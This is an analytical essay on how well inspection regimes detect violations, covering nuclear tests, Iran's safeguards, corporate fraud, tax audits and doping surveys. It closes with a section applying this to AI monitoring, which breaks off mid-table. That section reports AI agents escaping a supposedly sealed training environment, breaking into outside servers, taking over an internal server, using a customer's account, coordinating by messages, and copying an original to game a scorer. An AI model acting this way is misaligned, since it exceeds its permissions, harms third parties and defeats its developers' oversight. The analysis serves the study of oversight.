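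In a statement of 6 February, the CTBTO (2026) said its network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. That is good evidence of its reliability, but a network with only a 61% chance of detecting each test would still detect all six one time in 20. North Korea also announced its tests, whereas a state that broke a test ban would try to hide them.

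On the same day, Thomas DiNanno, the US State Department's under secretary for arms control, said in a speech that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 (*Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, Conference on Disarmament, 2026). He said that China had concealed its tests by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less energy reaches the surrounding rock. He also accused China of preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, treats the alleged 2020 test and the alleged preparations as separate claims because DiNanno gave no yield for the 2020 test.

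The CTBTO replied that its network had detected nothing on that date with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion, and that later analyses had not changed this finding. Eleven days later another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details, which NPR reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). He said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from China's Lop Nur test site, about 450 miles away, and he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. He also ruled out mining blasts and earthquakes, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*.

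In a second statement, the CTBTO (2026) confirmed that the network had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the CTBTO said it could not determine their cause with confidence from this data alone. Ben Dando, head of seismology at the Norwegian monitoring organisation NORSAR, told NPR that the mix of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion, but that the signal was weak and came from a single station. He thought nobody could yet confirm or rule out a test. China called the charge groundless. By mid-February no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a briefing from the Polish research institute PISM.

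The CTBTO's two statements are compatible, though the first sounds more reassuring. If China had set off a small explosion in a cavity, the network would probably have found nothing it could identify as a nuclear test, just as it would if there had been no explosion. The first statement therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for such a test, and should hardly change anyone's opinion about whether one took place. It is strong evidence against a large, unconcealed test, but the United States had not alleged one.

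The tremor is also weak evidence, because tremors are so common in the region. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reprocessed three days of the network's data with a method that searches for weak signals resembling those of earlier events. The search found 30 candidate events in the area, 12 of them on 22 June. The official bulletin lists only one event for that day. It occurred at a different time from the two in dispute, and Kitov considers it too strong to be mistaken for a hidden test. The search was automatic, and analysts have not confirmed the candidates. Their timing suggests that most were mining blasts or other industrial activity.

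Kitov also estimates that the official catalogue for the region is complete only above about magnitude 4. Ground motion at magnitude 2.75 is roughly 18 times weaker than at magnitude 4. He describes experiments with chemical explosives in which tunnel-shaped cavities weakened the signal by a factor of 5 to 10. A 1,000-tonne explosion would then look roughly like one of 100 to 200 tonnes, well below the network's limit. He says the Soviet Union once used a cavity at Azgir to hide a nuclear explosion from foreign seismometers. Concealment has other risks, because radioactive gas can escape through cracks in hard rock. Thick salt deposits are the safest place for such a test.

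Better detectors or a visit to the site might settle such disputes. In September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The CTBTO has been practising site inspections in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries. Its head, Robert Floyd, describes the exercise in Chernenko's interview *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*. The team investigates a fictional suspected test, using evidence that the organisers planted in the landscape.

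### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors worked in Iran almost every day. On 12 June the agency's board found that Iran had breached its obligations by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), which the Iranian news site Tabnak presents as the text of the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, describes what followed. Israel began bombing nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran agreed in September to resume inspections but cancelled the agreement in November.

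By February 2026, IAEA inspectors had made at least one visit since June 2025 to every Iranian nuclear facility that escaped the bombing, except a power plant under construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). They had not visited the bombed sites, where the agency had to rely on commercial satellite images. The images showed vehicles coming and going at a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but not what they carried. The IAEA could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium, how much enriched uranium it had, or where that uranium was.

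A new war began the next day, and by November the agency knew less. It wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or locate 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Its guidelines call for monthly checks of the highly enriched material, so inspectors had missed about 17 in a row. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* adds that the agency did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it held any nuclear material. Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power plant in September. That month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take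 ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance.

The agency rightly avoids claiming that Iran has moved uranium to a weapons programme or treating the lack of evidence for this as reassurance. Without access, inspectors would have found nothing whether or not Iran had moved uranium.

Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is some evidence against it, since a state with something to hide has a reason to refuse. But a state that had diverted nothing might refuse too. Iran says that inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens to attack its nuclear sites, and The Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. If inspections help an enemy choose its targets, they endanger states that comply as well as those that don't. This makes the refusal weaker evidence than it would be in peacetime.

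A stockpile is in one way easier to check later than an underground explosion. If inspectors return and find all 440.9 kg, they will know that Iran kept it, however long they were away. If some is missing, Iran could say it is under the rubble, and the inspectors might be unable to prove otherwise. Intelligence services may also learn something in the meantime, and the United States has offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work.

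### The record of verification itself

Baker, who studied nuclear treaties for lessons about verifying future AI treaties, reached a more favourable conclusion about the best verification systems than these cases suggest. He names IAEA safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the inspections under three American–Russian missile treaties, and the CTBTO's network. None has had a known major failure. At most a few serious attempts to cheat are known for each, and the systems detected all of them. The failures in Iraq and elsewhere happened under older and weaker arrangements.

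A system with no known failures also has a clean record, and what that record shows depends first on how many violations have been attempted. The three missile treaties have led to only one allegation of a serious secret violation. It came 26 years after the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty took effect, when the United States accused Russia of developing a banned missile. If a system has caught the only known attempt, its detection probability could be as low as 5%, because such a system would still catch a single attempt one time in 20. By the same one-in-20 standard, a system that had caught three out of three could have a detection probability as low as 37%.

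These bounds are too generous if an attempt becomes known only when the system detects it. Imagine ten states that each run a secret programme, under a system with a 10% chance of detecting each one. On average it detects one and the other nine remain unknown, so its record is one detected attempt and no known failures. A far better system that faced a single violator and caught it would have the same record. To tell the two systems apart, we need some other way to learn about missed violations.

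Baker acknowledges the problem and gives two reasons to think that few large nuclear secrets remain. States usually want others to know that they have the bomb, since a secret weapon deters nobody and brings no prestige. New leaders may also reveal what earlier ones concealed. Both reasons have some force, but the first applies mainly to states that have finished a weapon, and two of the ten that have done so, Israel and South Africa, were slow to announce it. The wish for prestige or deterrence also did not lead the Soviet Union to reveal its biological programme.

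The second reason applies more to old violations than to recent ones. If a secret has a 5% chance of coming out each year, 60% of secrets are still hidden after ten years and 21% after 30. On this assumption, the good record of the missile treaties of the 1980s and 1990s deserves more trust than the record of safeguards in the last decade. Comparisons between old and new systems are also unfair to the old ones, whose failures have had more time to emerge. Baker makes a related point about the Additional Protocol, which dates from the late 1990s and so has a much shorter record than the safeguards of the 1970s.

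The best support for his conclusion comes from actual detections. The CTBTO's network detected North Korea's nuclear explosions, and uranium particles found in Iran showed that environmental sampling can reveal activities that a state has not declared. These successes make it unlikely that the detectors don't work, but they don't establish how often a well-hidden violation would go undetected.

### Treaties that require little

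A record without reported violations may also have nothing to do with verification. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in their 1996 article *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that states may keep their treaties because the treaties require little of them. They were answering scholars who had observed that states mostly keep their treaties although they rarely face punishment for breaking them, and had concluded that enforcement matters little.

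They call a treaty deep if it makes states behave very differently from how they would have without it. A deeper treaty brings more joint benefit, but it also gives each party more to gain by cheating, so it needs a heavier threat of punishment to hold. In the inspection game, depth raises G. If a detected violator loses 1, a treaty that offers a gain of 0.1 from cheating needs a detection probability of only 9%. With a gain of 4, as in the earlier treaty example, it needs 80%. If the treaty merely commits a state to what it already intended to do, G is zero or less and the state complies without any inspection.

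The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited American and Russian warheads, comes close to this case. It had no verification measures of its own, and its limits formally applied on a single day. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, quoted by Baker, called it "domestic political theater". American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify Russian compliance once an older treaty's inspections ended, but expected Russia to comply anyway because a larger arsenal would have cost too much.

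Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, whom Downs and colleagues criticised, had argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that few violations are calculated and that most result from ambiguous wording, a lack of administrative capacity or the time it takes to change policy. If so, clearer rules and practical help do more than threats. This account is persuasive for a ministry that files its reports late, but it does not explain Biopreparat, which deliberately violated the convention.

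Another reply is that some treaties with good records were deep. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, many of them modern weapons they would otherwise have kept. Shallowness therefore can't be a general explanation of compliance in arms control. But the treaty supports the other half of the argument, since it came with some of the most intrusive inspections either side had ever accepted.

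Researchers have also tried to measure whether treaties change behaviour or only attract states that would have behaved well anyway. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that governments which accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments abroad were more likely to behave as it required. In 2005 Jana von Stein attributed much of that difference to the kinds of states that had signed. Arms control analysts face the same difficulty, because they can't observe what the parties would have done without the treaty.

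Depth can also differ between the parties. The biological convention required almost nothing of the United States, which had already given up its weapons, but would have required the Soviet Union to close a programme it wanted. American negotiators who judged the need for inspections by their own lack of temptation to cheat would have greatly underestimated it. An inspectorate could make the same mistake over time if it had a spotless record under an easy treaty and assumed that its methods would work under a harder one.

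### Detected breaches without consequences

In 1961, when negotiators were arguing about seismometers and inspection teams, Fred Iklé, a strategist who later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, pointed out in *After Detection—What?* that detection alone deters nobody. A violator loses something only if other governments respond, and they may prefer not to because a response is expensive, the evidence is inconclusive, or acknowledging the violation would discredit their own policy. DiNanno quoted the article in his speech of February 2026, then defended the American withdrawal from treaties that Russia had broken.

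It is easy to add this to the model. Suppose that other governments respond to a detected violation with probability r, and that a violator who meets no response keeps its full gain. Violating then stops paying only if

**D × r > G/(G + L)**

For the treaty with a threshold of 0.8, D must be above 0.89 if governments respond nine times out of ten. If they respond fewer than eight times out of ten, even perfect detection will not deter the state.

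Iraq, for example, kept using chemical weapons in its war with Iran after the violations had been detected and reported, because it faced so few consequences. UN experts confirmed in March 1984 that mustard gas and a nerve agent had been used against Iranian troops, in violation of the 1925 Geneva Protocol. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons without naming Iraq. It named Iraq two years later but imposed no sanctions, and Iraq went on using gas until the war ended in 1988.

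A government that doesn't intend to respond to a violation also has little reason to report it. O'Neill points out that governments choose how much evidence they need before they accuse anyone. That choice may depend on how much harm an accusation would do them. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded the flash near southern Africa that O'Neill discusses. A White House panel concluded in 1980 that it was probably not a nuclear explosion, but in February of that year President Carter had written in his diary that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had conducted a test. Israel belonged to the 1963 treaty, so a public finding against it would have created serious trouble for an American president. Baker considers the evidence mixed and treats the flash as the most significant possible exception to the test bans' good record.

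Delay in reporting has a similar effect on the record. American officials later dated the first flight tests of Russia's banned missile to about 2008. They raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014. For about six years, anyone who relied on official accusations would have thought Russia was complying with the INF Treaty, though American officials had reason to think otherwise for part of that time.

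## How have researchers measured the violations that inspectors missed?

Wars and defectors revealed some of the violations that arms control inspectors missed, but years later and one at a time. Tax offices, stock market regulators and sports bodies oversee thousands of people or companies, so researchers can estimate the missed violations statistically.

### Why counting the caught is not enough

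Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 companies and catches 30 of them breaking a rule in one year. If there are no false alarms, the share it catches is the violation rate v times the detection probability D:

**v × D = 3%**

If a regulator caught 3% of companies breaking a rule, then 3% may have broken it and all been caught, 10% may have broken it with three in ten caught, or every company may have broken it with 3% caught. The count rules out only violation rates below 3%. A longer record would more precisely measure the violation rate multiplied by the detection rate, but it would not separate the two. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

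Breaking the count down by type of company doesn't help either. If the regulator catches banks at twice the rate it catches shops, banks may violate the rules twice as often, or inspectors may be twice as likely to detect a violation at a bank.

To separate v from D, we need evidence that depends on only one of them. Researchers have used an event that suddenly improved detection, differences between inspectors who handled similar cases, and anonymous answers from inspectees.

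### The fall of Arthur Andersen

In 2001 Arthur Andersen was one of the five big accounting firms in the United States and audited about a fifth of large listed companies. One of them was Enron, an energy company that collapsed late that year in an accounting scandal. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar scandals at these companies.

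Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, use the increased scrutiny of former Andersen clients as a natural experiment. They compare 353 of these clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They count only misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003, so the managers had acted before they could know that scrutiny would increase. This matters because, in an inspection game, better detection normally changes the violation rate too.

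If both groups broke the rules equally often, the violation rate cancels when we divide one group's result by the other's:

**share caught among other companies / share caught among former Andersen clients = D under normal scrutiny / D under heightened scrutiny**

If heightened scrutiny exposed all the misconduct, the last term is 1 and the ratio equals the normal detection probability. In this case, D covers the misconduct from its start until the end of 2003 rather than a single year.

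Dyck and colleagues apply the method to four measures of misconduct. The case counts in the table follow from the totals and ratios they report.

| Misconduct | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Accounts restated for more than clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| All securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
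| Accounting cases announced by the SEC, the stock market regulator | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Their best estimate of D is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45, so about two frauds in three go undetected. This estimate pools only the first two rows, because new auditors were well placed to find false accounts but not every other kind of misconduct. For example, the auction house Sotheby's didn't tell its shareholders that it had fixed prices with a competitor. That counts as securities fraud, but an auditor might never notice it. Pooling all four measures gives 0.38.

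Between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies in an average year were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing this by 0.33, the detection ratio for false accounting, gives the study's main result, that about 10% of large US companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with an interval of 7% to 14%. This assumes that securities fraud is as hard to detect as false accounting. Using the ratio for securities fraud itself, 0.47, gives 7.2%. The frauds are only alleged, because companies settle these lawsuits before a court can decide whether they intended to deceive.

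The comparison would fail if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies. If they had committed fraud one and a half times as often, the true D would be 0.50 and the 10% would fall to about 7%. Dyck and colleagues check eight measures for the years 1998 to 2000 and find no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Four of these measures count misconduct that came to light, so the identification problem affects them too, because a lax auditor with dishonest clients could have the same count as a strict auditor with honest ones. The other four come from scores that predict manipulation from a company's accounts. They are better evidence because they can flag a company that nobody caught, although researchers built the scores from known cases.

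A later comparison also supports the assumption. Between 2004 and 2006, when the special suspicion had presumably faded, the ratio was 1.12 for restatements and 0.98 for SEC cases. It should have stayed well above 1 if Andersen's clients had simply been more dishonest, and fallen below 1 if the scrutiny had only brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway. For securities fraud the ratio was 0.63, which is not significantly different from 1, but with only 53 cases the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

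The assumption that scrutiny exposed all the fraud is almost certainly false. About a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who took the account to a new firm. If scrutiny exposed only 80% of the fraud, the normal D is 0.27 and the share of companies committing securities fraud is nearly 13%. The Enron scandal also made everybody more alert, so the other companies probably faced more scrutiny than in normal times. Both problems make the estimate of undetected fraud too low, so Dyck and colleagues call it a lower bound.

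The estimate is a lower bound only if the scrutiny produced no false alarms. A nervous new auditor might have insisted on restating accounts that its predecessor had reasonably accepted, and lawyers might have found it easier to win settlements from companies under suspicion. Either would make normal detection look less effective than it was.

Other methods give very different estimates. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey in which chief financial officers thought that 18% of companies managed their earnings to misrepresent performance. They also cite a statistical model by Zakolyukina, in which 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and D is 0.06. Dyck and colleagues themselves estimate that 41% of companies have accounting violations and that D is about a third. If D is a third, fraud is unprofitable only when the loss from detection is more than twice the gain. If D is 0.06, the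 loss must be nearly 16 times the gain.

### Differences between tax examiners

In the 1980s the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited random samples of tax returns to find out how much tax people evaded. Because the IRS chose the returns at random, the sample didn't depend on whom it suspected, but the audits still couldn't show how much evasion the examiners missed in those returns.

*An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) estimates the violations that tax examiners missed, using 2,267 audits of 1982 returns and 3,050 audits of 1985 returns. When the sample is weighted to represent the whole country, examiners found understated income on about two thirds of returns. The average understatement they found was $1,001 per return in 1982 and $1,141 in 1985.

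His method, detection controlled estimation, consists of two equations that he estimates together:

**income hidden = effect of the taxpayer's characteristics + chance**

**share of it detected = effect of the examiner and the type of return + chance**

The first equation includes characteristics such as income, tax rate, marital status and whether the taxpayer runs a business or a farm. If its result is zero or less, the model treats the taxpayer as honest. The share of evasion detected must be between 0 and 1. The data don't show the amount evaded or the share detected, only their product, which is the amount the examiner found.

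An examiner who finds nothing may have examined an honest return or missed everything in a dishonest one. An examiner who finds $500 may have found all of $500, half of $1,000 or a tenth of $5,000. For each return, researchers add up the probabilities of all these possibilities. They then choose the values in the two equations that make the actual audit results most likely.

Differences between examiners help to separate the equations. In each year, 43 examiners handled at least 15 of the returns. Some found evasion on about a quarter of their cases and others on more than 90%. Suppose that, on similar returns, one examiner finds an average of $600 of evasion and another finds $1,200. When they file, taxpayers don't know who will examine them, so the gap probably reflects the examiners' skill. That would mean the second examiner detects twice as large a share of the evasion as the first.

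This comparison shows only the examiners' relative skill. They could be detecting 50% and 100% of the hidden income, or 10% and 20%. To estimate the actual detection rates, Feinstein has to assume a particular mathematical form for the equations, in which the random variation in both follows a bell curve. He shows that under a different form, in which the effects multiply, the data would determine only the product of the average violation rate and the average detection rate.

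He describes the method more intuitively as, in effect, picking out the best examiners, assigning them the highest detection rates and measuring everyone else against them. Depending on the model, the best examiners detect between about 75% and more than 90% of evasion. If they really detected only half as much, the other examiners' rates would also halve and the estimate of total evasion would double.

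Feinstein's main result is that the average examiner detected about 50% of the hidden income in both 1982 and 1985. To estimate total evasion, the IRS should therefore multiply what its examiners found by 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985. He gives a 90% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.4 for these multipliers. One of his tables labels the same margins of error as standard errors, and if that label is correct, the interval should be wider.

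Some of the detailed results are hard to believe. Senior examiners detected 37% of evasion in 1982 and 52% in 1985, while the rate for ordinary examiners fell from 50% to 34%. Examiners are also worse, by the model's estimates, at detecting exaggerated deductions than hidden income, although deductions leave a paper trail. Feinstein takes this as a warning about the absolute levels. If he assumes instead that examiners detect every exaggerated deduction, the multiplier for 1985 rises from 1.96 to 2.77.

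The model's estimates can also be wrong if the examiners' cases differ in ways the data don't show. A supervisor might give the most suspicious returns to the best examiners, or an examiner might look harder at a taxpayer who seems dishonest. When Feinstein allows for a link between evasion and detection, he finds a strong one, and the estimated range across examiners narrows to about 40% to 70%. Like the simplest inspection games, his model leaves out false alarms.

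The IRS had reached nearly the same total with a different method. In 1976 its examiners rechecked some audited returns using records that ordinary examiners didn't have, and found considerable evasion that the first audit had missed. Using multipliers derived mostly from this exercise, the IRS estimated that it lost $46.2 billion in tax from people who filed returns for 1982, compared with Feinstein's $47 billion. This agreement makes a multiplier near 2 more credible. But both methods compare ordinary audits with better ones, so both would miss cash income that even the best examiner couldn't find.

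### Asking athletes about doping

Surveys can measure violations without relying on inspectors if violators are willing to admit what they did. Athletes have good reason not to admit doping. In a German study, 0.2% of athletes admitted doping when asked directly. Among athletes randomly assigned to a method that hid each person's answer, the estimated rate was 6.8%.

Warner invented the randomised response technique in 1965. In his version, chance decides whether a respondent answers a sensitive question or its opposite, and only the respondent knows which. Because both questions concern the sensitive subject, some people may suspect a trick. A later version therefore replaces one of them with a harmless question.

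Ulrich, Pope and colleagues (2018), in *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, used the later version at two events in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. Each athlete thought of somebody whose birthday they knew. If it fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether that person was born in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly broken anti-doping rules by using a banned substance or method in the past 12 months. A "yes" gave nobody away, but the total was informative:

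**share answering yes = 0.671 × doping rate + 0.329 × 0.5**

On average, 329 of every 1,000 athletes get the birthday question, and half of them, 164.5, say yes. If 457 say yes in total, the other 292.5 must come from the 671 who got the doping question. That gives a doping rate of 43.6%, the estimate for the World Championships. At each event, more than 93% of the athletes the team approached agreed to take part.

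| | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Doped in the past year, survey estimate | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 39.4–47.9% | 52.4–61.8% |
| Positive drug tests | 2 of 440 (0.5%) | 24 of 670 (3.6%) |

If the tested athletes were typical, testing at the World Championships caught about 1% of those who had doped in the past year, and testing at the Pan-Arab Games caught about 6%. These figures don't measure the laboratories' accuracy, because an athlete who had used a drug months earlier might have had none left in the body by the competition.

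Some athletes answered so quickly that they may not have read the questions, and they said "yes" more often than the rest. Without the fastest 30% or more of responses, the estimates fall to about 30% for the World Championships and between 45% and 49% for the Pan-Arab Games. Ulrich and colleagues argue that most other errors would make their figures too low. Dopers might lie, refuse to take part, or pretend that they had been given the birthday question. Random answers, however, would pull the estimates towards 50%, raising any estimate below that.

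The results took years to appear. They were under embargo until 2016, and the international athletics federation approved the paper for submission late that year. By then *The New York Times* had reported some of the estimates and a British parliamentary committee had published a manuscript.

### A second survey with a different answer

Researchers ran a second survey at these events. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reports the results; Andrea Petróczi had also worked on the first paper. The survey gave athletes five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and asked only how many were true. The estimated rates of doping were 21.2% at the World Championships and 10.6% at the Pan-Arab Games. At the World Championships the same athletes answered both surveys, while at the Pan-Arab Games each athlete received one of the two at random.

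Petróczi and colleagues warn against assuming that the higher estimate is closer to the truth. They point out that most surveys of this type have put doping in elite sport between 0 and 25%. They also cite a study in which the same people took both kinds of survey. The single question gave an estimate of 55.4%, while the count gave 12.8%.

Their own data show that many athletes didn't follow the instructions. To protect dopers, the survey combined "0" and "5" into a single answer. If everybody counts honestly, one athlete in 16, or about 6%, should choose it, whatever the doping rate. At the World Championships, 12.8% did. Petróczi and colleagues therefore assume that some athletes ignored the statements and picked one of the three lowest answers at random. On this assumption, 32% of the athletes did so and 21.2% had doped. If they had assumed that everybody followed the instructions, their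 doping estimate would have been about 1%.

For the Pan-Arab Games, the model that fitted best implied that nobody had doped. Petróczi and colleagues rejected it as unlikely and used the next best one. This was reasonable, but their 10.6% estimate therefore depends partly on what they already believed about doping.

In their reply, *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) point to a question about vitamins and other supplements that was included in both surveys at the Pan-Arab Games. The single-question survey produced an estimate that 70.1% of athletes used them, close to the 69% for men and 71% for women found in a review of other studies. The estimate from the counting survey was 8.6%.

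Ulrich and colleagues suggest that athletes undercounted because they had to keep a running total in their heads. A model in which athletes leave out 20% to 27% of true statements gives doping rates of 36.7% and 39.9%. Across all three sets of answers, this model fits about as well as the one by Petróczi and colleagues, although it fits worse for the World Championships. Ulrich and colleagues also created hypothetical data for 1,000 athletes, of whom 55% had doped, and who forgot a quarter of the true statements. The model by Petróczi and colleagues fitted these data well but gave a doping rate of only 11.2%.

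Surveys therefore have an identification problem too. A survey measures the doping rate times the chance that a doper reports it, so the counts fit either a low doping rate or a high rate that many dopers didn't report. The supplement question is good evidence against the counting survey's low estimates. It is weaker evidence for the high estimates, because athletes have little reason to lie about vitamins.

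The dispute matters less for the World Championships, where even the lower end of Petróczi and colleagues' interval, 9.7%, is about 20 times the rate of positive tests. At the Pan-Arab Games, a test caught 6% of past-year dopers according to one survey and 34% according to the other. For those Games, the counting survey's interval starts at 1.8%, below the rate of positive tests, so this survey alone can't show that the tests missed anyone.

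Surveys can still help compare doping between groups that are tested at different rates, where a count of positive tests would mix the effect of the extra tests with any difference in behaviour. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* found no more doping in sports that the US anti-doping agency rates as high-risk than in others. Athletes in the highest-risk group typically face the most tests, so the extra testing may be deterring them, as an inspection game would predict, or the risk ratings may be wrong.

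### What the methods need

| Method | Evidence beyond the count | Main assumptions | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden rise in scrutiny | A comparison group under normal scrutiny | Both groups violate equally often; heightened scrutiny finds everything | Too few missed violations if scrutiny is incomplete; too many if the scrutinised group is worse or draws more false alarms |
| Differences between inspectors | Results from inspectors with similar cases | The equations have the right form; the data capture how cases differ | Too few if even the best inspectors miss a lot; in either direction if the equations are wrong |
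| Anonymous survey | Answers from the inspectees | People understand the instructions and tell the truth | Too few if violators lie; careless answers can raise or lower the estimate |

The Andersen study and Feinstein's method both compare ordinary inspectors with better ones, so they miss any violation that nobody could find. Surveys don't have this limitation, but they need many respondents, so a randomised question couldn't show whether one particular government is hiding a weapon.

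Both methods use the violations that inspectors caught to estimate how many they missed, so neither works on a completely clean record. If neither former Andersen clients nor other companies had revealed any fraud, the ratio would have been zero divided by zero. If all 43 examiners had found nothing, there would have been no differences between them to analyse.

Heightened scrutiny could be informative even if it found no fraud, provided we knew what share of frauds it detects. If it had found none among the 353 former clients, the rule of three would put the upper limit on their violation rate at about 0.8% if the scrutiny detects every fraud, but at 8.5% if it detects one in ten.

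Some inspectorates can't use any of the three approaches, because their methods never change, all their inspectors use the same instruments, and nobody can question the inspectees in confidence or observe them independently, as satellites did for the air monitors. If such an inspectorate catches 3% of its inspectees in violation, the true violation rate could be anywhere from 3% to 100%, and if it catches none, the rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

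## What did the absence of reports mean in the monitoring of AI systems?

A developer of AI systems has tools that no tax office has. It can record everything a system does, put the same system in the same situation a thousand times, and retrain it if it misbehaves. One might expect such an inspector to know how many violations it misses. In July 2026, however, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. (An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps, for example by running programs or browsing the web.)

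### The developer as inspector

In this version of the inspection game, the developer is the inspector, the AI system is the inspectee, and the rule is whatever limit the developer has set, such as staying off the internet. The system's gain comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a program scores each attempt at a task, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentives" only in this sense and do not assume that the model thinks about rewards. The deterrence threshold can still apply, as it did in the model by Kolokoltsov and colleagues, where inspectees merely copied one another.

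OpenAI's technical report on the break-in describes an agent that, during training, had to recreate a piece of software without access to the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score, so training made such copying more likely.

Suppose a successful attempt scores 1 and a failed or disqualified one scores 0. If an agent can reliably solve the task honestly, it gains nothing by cheating and risks losing its point. If the task is impossible, honest work scores 0, so undetected cheating gains 1 and detected cheating loses nothing. The deterrence threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 0), or 100%, which means training favours cheating unless the inspector catches every case. Giving detected cheating a score of −4 would lower the threshold to 20%.

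The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. OpenAI's models have never solved 198 of them, and some may be impossible. These 198 are 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. Temptation may not explain the whole difference, because hard tasks take longer, and agents that worked longer were also more likely to join the board.

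The analogy with a human inspectee is limited in several ways. The game models in earlier sections assume that the inspectee has stable aims, but these agents' aims are hard to determine, even for people who can read their written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out its own investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

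Many errors are not strategic. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, describe an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. It reads customers' emails, saves them to a working file and sends the file, which still contains personal details. Each step looks reasonable, but together they leak personal data. An agent that leaks data by mistake doesn't become more careful when it is monitored, so better monitoring produces more reports without lowering the violation rate, until the developer uses the reports to retrain the system.

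Agarwal and colleagues warn that a model trained against a fixed monitor may learn to exploit the monitor's weaknesses. The monitor would then report fewer violations even if the model's behavior had not improved.

The rule of three also relies on 1,000 clean checks being 1,000 separate pieces of evidence, but checks on copies of one model are not fully independent. The copies share the same weaknesses, and in July they also shared their discoveries. A fault that appears only under unusual conditions could be absent from 1,000 runs and then appear in hundreds of runs at once.

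### From the first warning to the public report

OpenAI ran ExploitGym in an environment it had meant to seal off from the internet. It disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The table lists five episodes from OpenAI's account. All dates are in 2026.

| What the agents did | Began | Who noticed first | OpenAI traced it to its agents | Public disclosure |
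|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left messages for one another during training, then reached the internet | 12 May; internet by 26 May | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | Around 26 May | By 26 August |
| Took control of an internal software server | 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring, 27 June | 27 June; full takeover found 5 July | By 26 August |
| Used a customer's account at another outside company | By 9 July | OpenAI's investigators, by 20 July | By 20 July | By 26 August |
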